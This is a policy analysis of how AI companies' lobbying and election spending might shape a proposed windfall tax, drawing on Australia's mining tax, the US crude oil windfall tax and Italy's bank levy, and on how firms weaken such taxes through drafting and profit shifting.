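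Spending can also be low because a threat works. A company might tell a senator that it will fund a primary challenger if the senator supports a windfall tax. If the senator backs down, the company never has to spend the money, and researchers have nothing to count. Bombardini and Trebbi acknowledge that their totals omit this kind of power.

A high average return doesn't necessarily mean that companies spend too little on lobbying. In the earlier example, a company that owed $5 billion spent $450 million and reduced its expected tax by $4.5 billion. It gained an average of $10 per dollar spent, but the last dollar gained it only $1, so it was right to stop. This can't explain the result from Chen and colleagues, who tried to estimate the return on additional spending. Either their figure is too high, as they suspect it may be, or companies could have gained a lot by spending more. Kang's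 study can't settle the question, because her model assumes that companies spend the right amount.

Free-riding probably also keeps lobbying budgets small. Each company with profits abroad would have received the 2004 tax holiday even if it had left the lobbying to others. Managers also have to decide what to spend before they know who will win. Most likely, ordinary lobbying pays reasonably well and occasionally extremely well, and a small lobbying budget is poor evidence of small influence.

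### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86. Issue One counted $20 million in federal lobbying spending that quarter by 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

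Meta spent the most on lobbying in the second quarter, at $5.99 million, though this was 15 percent less than in the first quarter. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled.

These amounts don't follow profits. Nvidia would probably owe far more under a windfall tax than the other three companies combined, yet it spent less than Anthropic, which was barely profitable that quarter. A tax on large profits was probably not a main reason Anthropic and OpenAI increased their lobbying.

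Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog group POGO. POGO must count differently from Stan, because its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's figures add up to $4.42 million.

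### Whether the tax proposals raised spending

The main tax proposals appeared between June and October, so the third quarter is the first in which they could have had much effect on lobbying spending. Sanders released the text of his bill on June 18, 12 days before the second quarter ended. Kelly introduced his on September 24, with six days left in the third. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from the reported growth rates, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

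| Quarter of 2026 | Tax proposals released | Meta | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (POGO's count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | None of the five below | About $7.0 million | About $2.6 million | – |
| April–June | Sanders | $5.99 million | $3.17 million | About $6.1 million |
| July–September | Warner, Casar, Wyden's white paper, Kelly | $5.9 million | – | $7.5 million |

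Lobbying spending was already rising before the tax proposals appeared, and it kept rising afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic increased theirs by 23 percent in the second quarter, which was almost over when Sanders released his text. The three companies in POGO's count increased theirs by 23 percent in the third quarter. The two groups aren't identical, but nothing in these figures suggests that the tax bills made lobbying grow faster. Meta's spending fell slightly, even though it has large profits to protect.

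The rise in POGO's count was about $1.4 million, which is small compared with the proposed taxes. Casar's bill alone could have cost OpenAI $300 million for the third quarter. But companies had little reason to spend much on bills that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass. If OpenAI gave Casar's bill a 1 percent chance, the expected cost to the company was $3 million for each quarter the tax lasted. The record so far is therefore weak evidence of what the companies would do if a windfall tax came close to passing.

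The companies also had many other reasons to lobby. POGO reports that members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and about half aim to reduce harms from the technology. AI companies want a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and the Senate has removed one such provision from a bill. Data centers have become unpopular with voters. Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad, while Anthropic has called for stricter export controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. Meta lost major court cases over child safety in Los Angeles and New Mexico, and Issue One thinks these losses explain much of the industry's lobbying early in the year.

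The companies' disclosures can't separate these causes, because a lobbying report lists the issues and bills a lobbyist worked on but gives only one total. Chen and colleagues reproduce a 2004 report in which a lobbying firm earned $260,000 from the computer maker Dell for work on five subjects, including taxes, homeland security and a Navy computer network. The report doesn't show whether taxes accounted for $5,000 of that or $200,000.

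OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement in the second quarter, according to Stan. Gold's account of the third quarter highlights antitrust. Neither mentions the tax proposals, but news stories usually cover only a few of the issues in a report. A better test would count how many of each company's reports mention a particular tax bill and check whether companies that would owe more mention it more often. Chen and colleagues counted tax-related reports in a similar way for the 2004 law. The reports for the last quarter of 2026, due in January, will be the first to cover a full quarter after Kelly introduced his bill.

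Even a careful count would miss some lobbying, because lobbyists have to report only if they meet several conditions at once, including spending more than 20 percent of their working time on lobbying and contacting at least two covered officials in a quarter. In a preliminary draft, Nagaraj looked for unreported lobbying using location data from 179 million smartphones. Nagaraj identified phones that were regularly in tax lobbyists' offices and tracked them to company headquarters, the Capitol and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

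Nagaraj then looked at three groups of tax audits that the IRS began in 2019, each on a single tax issue. In the weeks after the audits began, the 288 affected companies each sent 0.3 to 1 additional lobbyist to IRS headquarters, compared with other companies under audit. Up to 40 percent of the companies that sent lobbyists disclosed no lobbying at all. The share was 72 percent among those that worked through trade associations, which don't have to name the members they represent.

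A phone's location doesn't reveal what its owner discussed, and some visits may have been ordinary arguments about an audit. The failure to disclose may also have been legal. But because the IRS chose when to start the audits, the study is better evidence than the 2026 totals that a tax threat leads companies to seek influence. It also suggests watching the tax agency if Congress passes a windfall tax, since much of the companies' response could take place there and never appear in a lobbying report.

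### What the companies say about taxes

In public, AI companies have sounded open to taxation. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government could pay for a basic income through "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax." OpenAI's paper on industrial policy also calls for tax reform.

OpenAI and Anthropic focus their policy efforts differently, however. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was taking its ideas for sharing the gains from AI to the states, where they had a better chance, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. Anthropic has concentrated on transparency, export controls and government testing of models, and has supported state transparency laws. Axios notes that companies can propose sweeping policies knowing that Congress probably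 won't adopt them.

Amodei's "taxes on relevant companies" could mean Casar's tax, Kelly's or something much milder. Nvidia and Meta don't appear to have taken a prominent public position on any of the proposed taxes. A company that wanted to weaken a tax without seeming greedy could keep supporting it in principle while its lobbyists tried to weaken the definitions in it.

### Money in the midterm elections

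AI companies' executives and investors have put far more money into elections than the companies have reported spending on lobbying. Most of it went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent roughly $18 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

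The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) identifies a single national framework as the industry's most consistent demand.

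A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. AI election money therefore doesn't all oppose regulation, let alone taxes. Anthropic's gift may still support election spending indirectly if it pays for policy work that other donors would have had to fund. Leading the Future started ten months before Sanders released his bill, so it can't have been created in response to the bill.

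The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on one House candidate in Manhattan, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

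Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, and that anger about data centers helped Democrats in a year when they took control of Congress. On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

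*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the totals are a weak guide to AI spending alone.

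Campaign groups can claim high success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. By Sledge's count, AI super PACs had put just 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October.

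Losses in competitive races, by contrast, can understate the effect of spending. A group spends most where its candidate is in trouble, so it can lose often even if each advertisement wins votes. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. The results show that money couldn't overcome the voters' mood, but they don't show that it had no effect.

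For a windfall tax, the effect on sitting members of Congress may matter more than the number of races won. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power came from lawmakers' fear of them, and defeats like these reduce that fear. Sanders told Roll Call in June that the AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents made it harder to negotiate with them. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and its donors could easily replace what it spent. All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million, less than Nvidia earned every three hours in its latest quarter.

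## How firms shape a tax before it becomes law

A company can escape most of a windfall tax, without defeating it, if it gets lawmakers to change a few definitions and dates while they draft the bill. These changes can remove nearly all the revenue while leaving the headline rate the same.

### Six places to change a draft

The $100 million data center earns $40 million a year, which is $30 million above its normal return of $10 million. A 50 percent tax on that excess would cost the owner $15 million a year, or $150 million over ten years. The table shows what the owner would pay if lawmakers made only one change to the draft.

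| Part of the draft | Change | Tax over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| – | No change | $150 million |
| Who pays | Only companies that sell AI models | Nothing |
| Threshold | First $20 million of excess profit is exempt | $50 million |
| Normal return | 20% instead of 10% | $100 million |
| Investment allowance | A quarter of excess profit is exempt | $112.5 million |
| Start date | Two years later | $120 million |
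| Expiry date | After five years | $75 million |

The allowance lowers the effective rate on excess profit from 50 to 37.5 percent, because the 50 percent rate applies to only three quarters of that profit. Several changes together can reduce the tax much further. Suppose lawmakers allowed a 20 percent return, exempted a quarter of the remaining profit, started the tax two years late and ended it three years after that. Although the law would still set a rate of 50 percent, the owner would pay $7.5 million a year for three years, or $22.5 million in total, which is 15 percent of the original amount.

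Any of these changes can be sensible. A threshold spares small companies the paperwork, and a 10 percent return may be too little for a risky project. A delayed start gives tax officials time to prepare, and an expiry date limits the damage from a tax that works badly. Lobbyists will offer the same reasons, so the official justification for a change is weak evidence of why lawmakers accepted it. Better evidence comes from who took part in the drafting, and whether the change helps every company with the stated problem or mainly those that asked for it.

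### Australia's mining tax

Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced the Resource Super Profits Tax on May 2, 2010, during a boom in mineral prices. It would have taken 40 percent of mining profits above a normal return. The government would also have refunded the royalties mines pay to the states and paid companies for deductions they couldn't use, so it would have shared losses as well as profits. Ken Henry, the head of the Treasury, told a Senate committee that such a tax shouldn't affect decisions about investment, output or jobs. His evidence appears in the Parliament of Australia's *The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax*, a chapter of a report from an opposition-led committee.

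The mining industry spent A$22 million on an advertising campaign against the tax. The campaign ran for 53 days, according to The Conversation's *Hearts, minds and hip pockets*. The Minerals Council of Australia, the main industry association, paid A$17.2 million, mostly for television. BHP Billiton added A$4.2 million and Rio Tinto A$537,000, according to London Mining Network's *How much does it cost to bring down a prime minister?* (2011).

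Outspending its opponents was only part of how the industry won. Business News' *Lobbyists pitched industry view against gov't* reports that the government had an advertising budget of A$38 million. But *Media framing of the Resources Super Profits Tax*, by Gilding, Merlot and colleagues, found that stories in the major newspapers leaned heavily against the tax and treated the industry's interests as the nation's. Small mining companies also joined the campaign, although many had no profits to tax and might have gained from the refunds. The government had expected them to work this out, but *The power of hope* (2016) argues that industry leaders appealed to their hopes of extraordinary returns.

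In late June, Labor members of parliament replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard. He had lost support because of the mining campaign and because he had shelved his climate policy. On July 2, Gillard announced a new tax that her ministers had negotiated with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata.

The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal, while the government extended an older tax to more oil and gas projects. The headline rate for mining fell from 40 to 30 percent. An "extraction allowance" then exempted a quarter of the profit, which lowered the effective rate to 22.5 percent. The government would credit royalties against the tax but no longer refund them or pay for unused deductions.

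These changes cut expected revenue for the first two years by A$7.5 billion, or more than 60 percent, according to the Australian Government's *Appendix C* (2010). The forecast fell only from A$12 billion to A$10.5 billion because the government had also raised its forecasts of mineral prices, which added A$6 billion. The cut was worth about A$340 for every dollar spent on advertising. Like the $220 return on the American tax holiday, that ratio is calculated as if one winning campaign produced the whole result.

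The most generous change was probably an option to deduct the market value of an existing mine over its remaining life, up to 25 years. Suppose a mine made A$200 million a year, was worth A$2 billion in May 2010 and had 20 years left. The owner could deduct A$100 million a year. At 22.5 percent, the tax on the other A$100 million would be A$22.5 million, and an owner who already paid that much in royalties would owe nothing more. A rich deposit is worth A$2 billion because buyers expect large profits from it, so the deduction exempted much of the rent the government wanted to tax. This was fair to a company that had just bought a mine at full price, but much less necessary for one that had owned its mine for decades.

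The way the government negotiated is the best evidence of influence. Ministers negotiated with three companies, leaving out 317 other mining companies that the tax would affect, and no Treasury official was in the room. Henry accepted as "relatively accurate" a description of ministers stepping out to phone the Treasury to check what the companies had just told them. The Senate committee objected that several features favored the three companies, including a rule that let the owner of several mines use losses at one to reduce the tax on another. After the deal, the Minerals Council stopped campaigning. The smaller companies' association continued but probably spent less than A$2 million, so the concession to three companies removed most of the opposition's funding.

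Some of the redesign may still have been sound. Paying companies for unused deductions would have exposed taxpayers to the cost of failed mines, and investors may have doubted that a future government would pay. Once the government dropped those payments, it made sense to allow a higher normal return, because investors would bear more of the risk. A Minerals Council spokesman said the original tax would have caused companies to shelve projects (B&T, *Mining Companies Bankroll New Ad Campaign Linking Taxes To Public Services*). But Henry agreed with the committee's chair that the replacement would be worse for investment and jobs than the original, mainly because mines with low profits would still have to pay royalties. It is therefore hard to explain the whole deal as a fix for flaws in the original tax.

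The tax took effect in July 2012 and raised a net A$340 million in two years, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (2014). Low prices can't be the only reason it raised so little. In the second half of 2013, the three largest iron ore miners made A$16.1 billion, and their profits rose by 81 percent. *Australia's mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint* reports that only BHP Billiton had to pay the tax for that period. Heavy investment, which companies could write off immediately, probably also reduced the revenue. Any increase in state royalties could have reduced it too, because the state would receive money that otherwise went to the federal government.

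The opposition's senators blamed the design of the tax for the shortfall. Government senators called the opposition's report "an intensely political document" in *Dissenting Report by Senator Bishop*. But the Australian Greens, who had wanted a review of the tax's revenue from early on, agreed that the tax had missed much of the large miners' windfall. Sadiq and Mack (2015), in *"Re-thinking" the influence of regulatory capture in the development of government regulation*, conclude that mining companies captured the law. They used capture theory to interpret public information, so their conclusion doesn't independently test the theory, though the negotiations and the revenue both fit it.

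A new conservative government repealed the tax in September 2014, with help from a small party whose leader, Clive Palmer, had large mining interests. In the previous quarter the tax had raised A$600,000, against a forecast of A$150 million, according to the Australian Treasury's *Mining Tax Failure* (2014). The government also repealed spending that Labor had linked to the tax, and it expected to save about A$50 billion over ten years. The 2010 concessions had made the tax easy to abolish because they left it raising hardly any revenue.

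### The American oil tax

The United States taxed oil windfalls from 1980 to 1988. President Jimmy Carter wanted to remove price controls on oil, and many in Congress would probably have refused without a tax on the resulting gains. Despite its name, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was charged on each barrel rather than on profit, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains. Producers paid a share of the difference between the market price and a base price that rose with inflation. On most oil from older fields, that share was 70 percent for the large integrated companies and 50 percent for independent producers.

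The House and Senate disagreed over exemptions. The House bill had almost none and would have raised $277 billion. The Senate bill had a higher rate but would have raised $99 billion less, mainly because of its exemptions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Windfall Profits Tax Bill*. Negotiators settled on $227.3 billion, almost exactly halfway between the two. The final law exempted oil owned by state and local governments, Native Americans, and certain schools and medical charities, along with new oil from much of Alaska.

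Forecasters expected producers to pay $393 billion in windfall tax by 1990, before subtracting the income tax they would save by deducting it. Producers actually paid $80 billion. The exemptions in the 1980 law don't explain the gap, because the forecasts already accounted for them. If lobbyists won those exemptions, the cost to the public was the difference between the House bill and the compromise, roughly $50 billion.

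Congress added more exemptions in 1981 and 1982. In the Congressional Budget Office report *Revenue Effects of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act*, Nason (1983) estimated the revenue lost to these exemptions separately from the effect of lower oil prices.

| Fiscal year | Forecast in 1980 | Forecast in 1983 | Fall in forecast | Cost of later exemptions and rate cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $35.1 billion | $13.8 billion | $21.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
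| 1988 | $44.2 billion | $9.0 billion | $35.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

The later concessions therefore account for only 4 to 6 percent of the fall. They would have cost more if oil had stayed expensive, since each exempt barrel would have escaped a larger tax, but most of the fall came from lower oil prices, which American lobbyists did not cause. In 1980 the average world price was $32.37 a barrel and the base price for most older oil was $12.81, so a large company paid almost $14 in tax on a barrel sold at the world price. By 1988 the price had fallen to $13.25 and inflation had raised the base price to $19.54, so there was no windfall left to tax.

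Some of the concessions of 1981 were also good policy. A tax on each barrel, unlike a tax on rent, can discourage production, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that this one reduced American output by 1.2 to 8 percent. Cutting the rate on newly discovered oil made sense because companies could decide not to look for it. The exemption for stripper wells, which produce very little oil each day, is harder to defend. Congress gave it only to independent producers, while a large company with an identical well still paid 60 percent. The cost of pumping the oil doesn't depend on the size of the owner, so the exemption looks more like a response to political influence than an attempt to fix the tax. Independent producers and royalty owners were numerous and had members of Congress to speak for them.

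Ronald Reagan promised to repeal the windfall tax on oil when he ran for president in 1980, but it survived while it was raising substantial revenue, including nearly $55 billion from 1981 to 1983. Congress repealed it in August 1988, after it had raised just $15 million in 1987. Even without repeal, the law required a phaseout to begin by January 1991, however little the tax had raised, so it would have ended long before the high oil prices of the 2000s.

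### Italy's bank levy

In August 2023 the Italian government surprised banks with a one-off tax of 40 percent on part of the increase in their net interest margin, the difference between the interest they receive and the interest they pay. The European Central Bank (ECB) had raised interest rates, and ministers complained that banks weren't passing the benefit on to savers. Bank shares fell sharply, and the economy ministry quickly promised that no bank would pay more than 0.1 percent of its assets, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB criticises new Italian tax on windfall bank profits* (2023).

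Parliament later changed the cap to 0.26 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The business association Unimpresa calculated that this reduced the tax's maximum revenue by only €40 million, from €3.29 billion to €3.25 billion. Banks also asked to deduct the levy from their other taxes, but Parliament refused. Unimpresa estimated that the deduction would have cost the state €800 million to €900 million.

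Italy then made a much larger concession by letting banks avoid the tax if they put two and a half times the amount owed into a reserve that they couldn't pay out to shareholders. A bank that owed €100 million could keep the money if it set aside €250 million of its profit. The reserve still counted as top-quality capital, and the bank could still pay dividends out of its other profits. Fonte and Za (2023) reported in *Italy risks raising next to nothing from bank tax, sources say* that managers would find it hard to justify paying the tax. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had hoped the levy would raise just under €3 billion, but it raised nothing in its first year.

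The reserve option is easier to defend as an honest correction than anything in the Australian deal. The ECB, which had no profits at stake, warned in September that the tax would make it harder for banks, especially small or thinly capitalized ones, to build up capital against a crisis. LUHNIP (2023), a policy institute at Luiss University in Rome, added that the tax would take a share of banks' profits in good years without accounting for the earlier years when near-zero interest rates had squeezed them. Ten days after the ECB published its opinion, news agencies reported a draft amendment containing the reserve option, which directly addressed the ECB's main objection.

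But the government offered the option to every bank, including those with plenty of capital. UniCredit would have owed about €440 million, according to *Italian banks add 4.5 billion euros in capital due to one-off tax*. It planned to give shareholders more than €6.5 billion for the same year, and its chief executive had called the effect of the tax "not meaningful". Lawmakers could have restricted the option to weaker banks and still collected from UniCredit. The banking lobby opposed the levy, and the result was worth about €2.5 billion to its members, though falling share prices and the ECB may have influenced the government more than the lobby did.

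Two years later, the government tried again to collect the money. Its budget law for 2026 lets a bank free its reserve by paying 27.5 percent of it in 2026 or 33 percent a year later. From 2029, any payout to shareholders will count as coming from the reserve first and trigger the original tax, as Manguso and Del Gatto (2026) explain in *La distribuibilità della "riserva utili 2023" delle banche*. Because the reserve is two and a half times the tax, a bank that pays 27.5 percent of it pays 69 percent of what it first owed. The government expected €1.7 billion in 2026 from reserves of about €6.2 billion. The reserve option may therefore turn out to have only delayed and reduced the tax, a much smaller gain than the banks seemed to have won in 2023.

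Galli, Martino and Peviani (2025), in *Le misure della Legge di Bilancio su banche, assicurazioni, SIM e SGR*, find it strange that a government which had encouraged banks to build up capital would now push them to pay it out. The bargaining now happens every year. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Manovra*, Antonio Tajani, who leads one of the governing parties, ruled out a tax on excess profits in the next budget in October 2026, but promised a "contribution" from banks and insurers, with gentle treatment for local cooperative banks. Talks were still going on in early December.

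### What counts as an AI business

Lawmakers in these cases taxed oil, iron ore and interest, which are easy to identify. AI is harder to isolate because it is becoming part of nearly everything that large technology companies sell. Sanders's bill would require companies to separate their AI operations from the rest of their business. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon blurred.

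Suppose a technology company makes a profit of $60 billion a year from advertising and loses $5 billion on a chatbot. Its AI models also choose which advertisements people see. If the tax covers only the sale of access to models, the company reports an AI loss of $5 billion and owes nothing. If it covers every business that depends on AI, the company reports an AI profit of $55 billion. Lawmakers might compromise by making the advertising business pay the AI business for using its models. A charge of $10 billion would produce an AI profit of $5 billion, while a charge of $4 billion would produce a loss. The company would propose the charge, and officials would struggle to find a market price to compare it with.

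Australia had a milder version of this problem. It taxed the value of ore at the mine gate, but BHP Billiton and Rio Tinto carried their ore to the coast on their own railways and sold it there, so someone had to estimate what it had been worth at the mine.

The definition also determines which companies pay. A law limited to companies that develop models would miss Nvidia. If lawmakers tried to include it, Nvidia could argue, truthfully, that its chips also run video games and weather forecasts. A cloud company could say the same of its data centers. Each exclusion would have a reasonable argument for it, but together they could leave a tax on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have little profit to tax.

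### Allowances for research and data centers

Companies can already deduct the full cost of much of their equipment immediately. If a 50 percent windfall tax allowed the same deduction, the owner of the $100 million data center would save $50 million at the start and pay $20 million a year.

The write-off and the normal return allowance both exempt the normal return from tax, so a company should get only one of them. If the owner could write off the whole cost and also exclude $10 million a year as a normal return, the yearly tax would fall by $5 million, to $15 million. To investors who require a 10 percent return, saving $5 million a year is worth $50 million, as much as the write-off saved at the start. Few voters would spot the error, because each allowance is reasonable on its own.

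Experts disagree about Wyden and Warner's proposals to end the existing write-off for data centers. The Tax Foundation's Andrew Lautz, Richard DiSalvo and Garrett Watson, whom Leddy cites, prefer to treat all industries alike and tax the profits that result. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute thinks companies would build the data centers without subsidies. If he is right, the public would get little in return for an extra allowance in a windfall tax.

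A research allowance would be even harder to limit, because a company can describe nearly all of the training for a commercial model as research. Past losses could matter more. If a windfall tax used the profits and losses that companies report to investors, and let them carry losses forward, Anthropic could use its $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes to shelter the same amount of future profit. At a 50 percent rate, this would save the company $36.2 billion, although the charge involved no cash. Ordinary tax rules would probably not allow this deduction, but a new tax needs its own rule for such charges.

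An expiry date makes an immediate write-off more valuable. A company that expects the tax to end in five years can keep buying chips until then and defer its taxable profit until after the tax expires. Some model builders might not need to do this, since a five-year tax that began in 2028 could end before they made steady profits.

### Who has the figures

Officials can't draft any of these rules well without information from the companies. In Australia the Treasury checked the three miners' numbers, but the revenue depended on how each company would value its own mines. Several details were still undecided after the announcement. When Henry was asked whether a company with profits of A$51 million would pay tax on A$1 million or on the whole amount, he said the question needed further consideration. At a rate of 22.5 percent, the difference in tax for such a company was A$11.25 million. Gillard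 gave much of the remaining work to a group under Don Argus, a former chairman of BHP Billiton, whose close knowledge of the industry was a reason both for and against choosing him.

American officials were better prepared in 1980, because years of price controls had sorted the country's oil into categories. Nason notes that the tax required data on how much oil each property produced and of what type. Nobody had collected similar data for natural gas, so he thought a detailed windfall tax on gas might be unworkable. AI is closer to gas in this respect. The companies know what a training run costs, how much computing power one division uses on behalf of another and which products depend on a model, while outsiders mostly have to guess.

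Kelly told Bloomberg Government in the spring that he had held a "number of conversations" with AI companies about how they might contribute to his fund. The meetings are not evidence of capture, because it was prudent to consult the companies and he went on to propose three taxes on the industry. Australia's experience suggests that it matters which companies took part and whether tax officials were there. Mike Young, who ran the small mining company BC Iron, learned of the 2010 deal from the television news. His company then had to model the tax six times, under different assumptions, to estimate what it might owe, while he supposed that the three companies in the negotiations had needed to do so only once.

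## How a tax or a promise is weakened afterwards

Once a windfall tax is law, the taxed company still decides which of its subsidiaries earns the profit, and it prepares the accounts that tax officials check. It can also ask its own government to fight a tax that another country imposes. The people who made a voluntary promise can often agree among themselves to change it.

### Moving the profit abroad

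Suppose an AI company sells access to its model for $50 billion a year and has costs of $20 billion, leaving a profit of $30 billion. Its home country charges a windfall tax of 50 percent on profit above $10 billion, so the company owes $10 billion. Without moving any engineers, customers or data centers, the company then transfers the rights to the model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent tax rate and pays the subsidiary a license fee on every sale. The fee counts as a cost at home, which reduces the profit subject to the windfall tax, and is taxed as the subsidiary's income at 5 percent.

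The table shows the result in billions of dollars, leaving out the ordinary corporate tax at home.

| License fee, as a share of sales | Fee | Profit left at home | Windfall tax | Tax abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

With a 40 percent fee, the company's home profit falls to the threshold and it owes no windfall tax. Each percentage point added to the fee saves the group $225 million a year, so it can afford to hire very good economists to defend a higher fee.

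Most countries require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. That rule works well for steel or wheat but badly for a leading AI model, because developers rarely sell the full rights to one and officials have few real prices to compare. A subsidiary that acquires the rights to a model also has to pay a fair price for them. That price is low while nobody knows whether the model will sell, so a company that expects a windfall tax has a reason to transfer the rights early.

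A company could also split up to lower its tax. The Windfall Trust warns that higher rates on larger companies would encourage this, and a high threshold has the same effect. In the example, three companies that each earned $10 billion would owe nothing. The law can count a parent and its subsidiaries as one company, but that doesn't help if the parent splits into three independent companies and gives its shareholders stock in each.

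The Windfall Trust cites estimates that companies shift around 40 percent of global corporate profits offshore, costing governments $100 billion to $240 billion in revenue a year. The research behind the 40 percent figure covers only the profits that multinationals earn outside their home countries, so the figure doesn't apply to all corporate profits. At a 20 percent tax rate, the lost revenue would correspond to $500 billion to $1.2 trillion of shifted profit a year.

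A windfall tax would give American AI companies a stronger reason to move profit abroad. Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate taxes in the United States, according to the Windfall Trust, although it earns less than half of its revenue there. But it currently has little to gain from moving more profit. A company saves 6 cents by moving a dollar of profit from a country with a 21 percent rate to one with a 15 percent rate. If the first country added a 50 percent windfall tax, the saving would be 56 cents.

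### Old losses and computing charges

Most profit taxes let a company subtract past losses from later profits, which is called carrying losses forward. This is reasonable because a company that loses $10 billion one year and earns $10 billion the next has made nothing overall. If a windfall tax had the same rule, an AI company that lost $30 billion while building its models and then had $20 billion a year of excess profit would pay no windfall tax in its first profitable year and would be taxed on only $10 billion in its second.

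The rule is easier to abuse when a profitable company can buy a failing one for its losses. American income tax law restricts the use of purchased losses and generally lets old losses cancel no more than 80 percent of a year's taxable income. Under that limit, the company in the example would pay tax on $4 billion in the first year and $6 billion in the second. The total is the same as without the limit, but the government gets some of it earlier, which matters if the tax might not last. A windfall tax would need its own versions of these limits, and companies could ask the tax agency to interpret them generously.

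Companies like Google and Microsoft both develop AI products and rent out computing power, so one part of the group has to charge another for computing power. Suppose an AI division has $20 billion in sales, uses computing power that costs the group's cloud division $6 billion to supply, and has $4 billion in other costs. If the cloud division charges only its cost, the AI division's profit is $10 billion. If it charges $12 billion, the AI division's profit falls to $4 billion, but the group's total profit doesn't change.

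Officials can partly judge the price from what cloud companies charge outsiders. But large customers negotiate discounts, and perhaps no outsider buys as much as the group's own AI division. Officials might reasonably argue for $8 billion and the company for $12 billion. At a 50 percent rate, that $4 billion difference would change the tax by $2 billion.

### Who checks the accounts

Disputes like these can outlast several governments. In October 2023 Microsoft told investors that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for the years 2004 to 2013, mainly because of how the company had divided profit among subsidiaries in different countries. Microsoft disputed the bill. The IRS had hired a private law firm to help with the audit, and Microsoft challenged the hiring in court. In 2019 Congress barred outside contractors from questioning witnesses in tax audits.

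A legislature can weaken every tax at once by cutting the tax agency's budget. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $80 billion in extra funding over ten years, but has since taken back more than $40 billion. The IRS also lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Although these cuts had nothing to do with AI, they would make an AI windfall tax harder to collect.

The savings are small compared with the revenue at stake. Hiring 100 specialists at $300,000 each would cost a government $30 million a year. In the licensing example, if those specialists reduced the fee by one percentage point, they would bring in $250 million a year.

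A company also has a financial incentive to make an aggressive claim. If losing the dispute means repaying the tax it saved plus a 20 percent penalty, the company still comes out ahead on average unless its chance of losing is above 83 percent. In the United States, a company can usually avoid the penalty by documenting a reasonable method for setting its prices, so it risks little beyond interest and legal fees. Nagaraj's phone-location study, in which companies sent lobbyists to IRS headquarters soon after audits began, suggests that they would also argue their case in person.

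### Pressure from a company's home government

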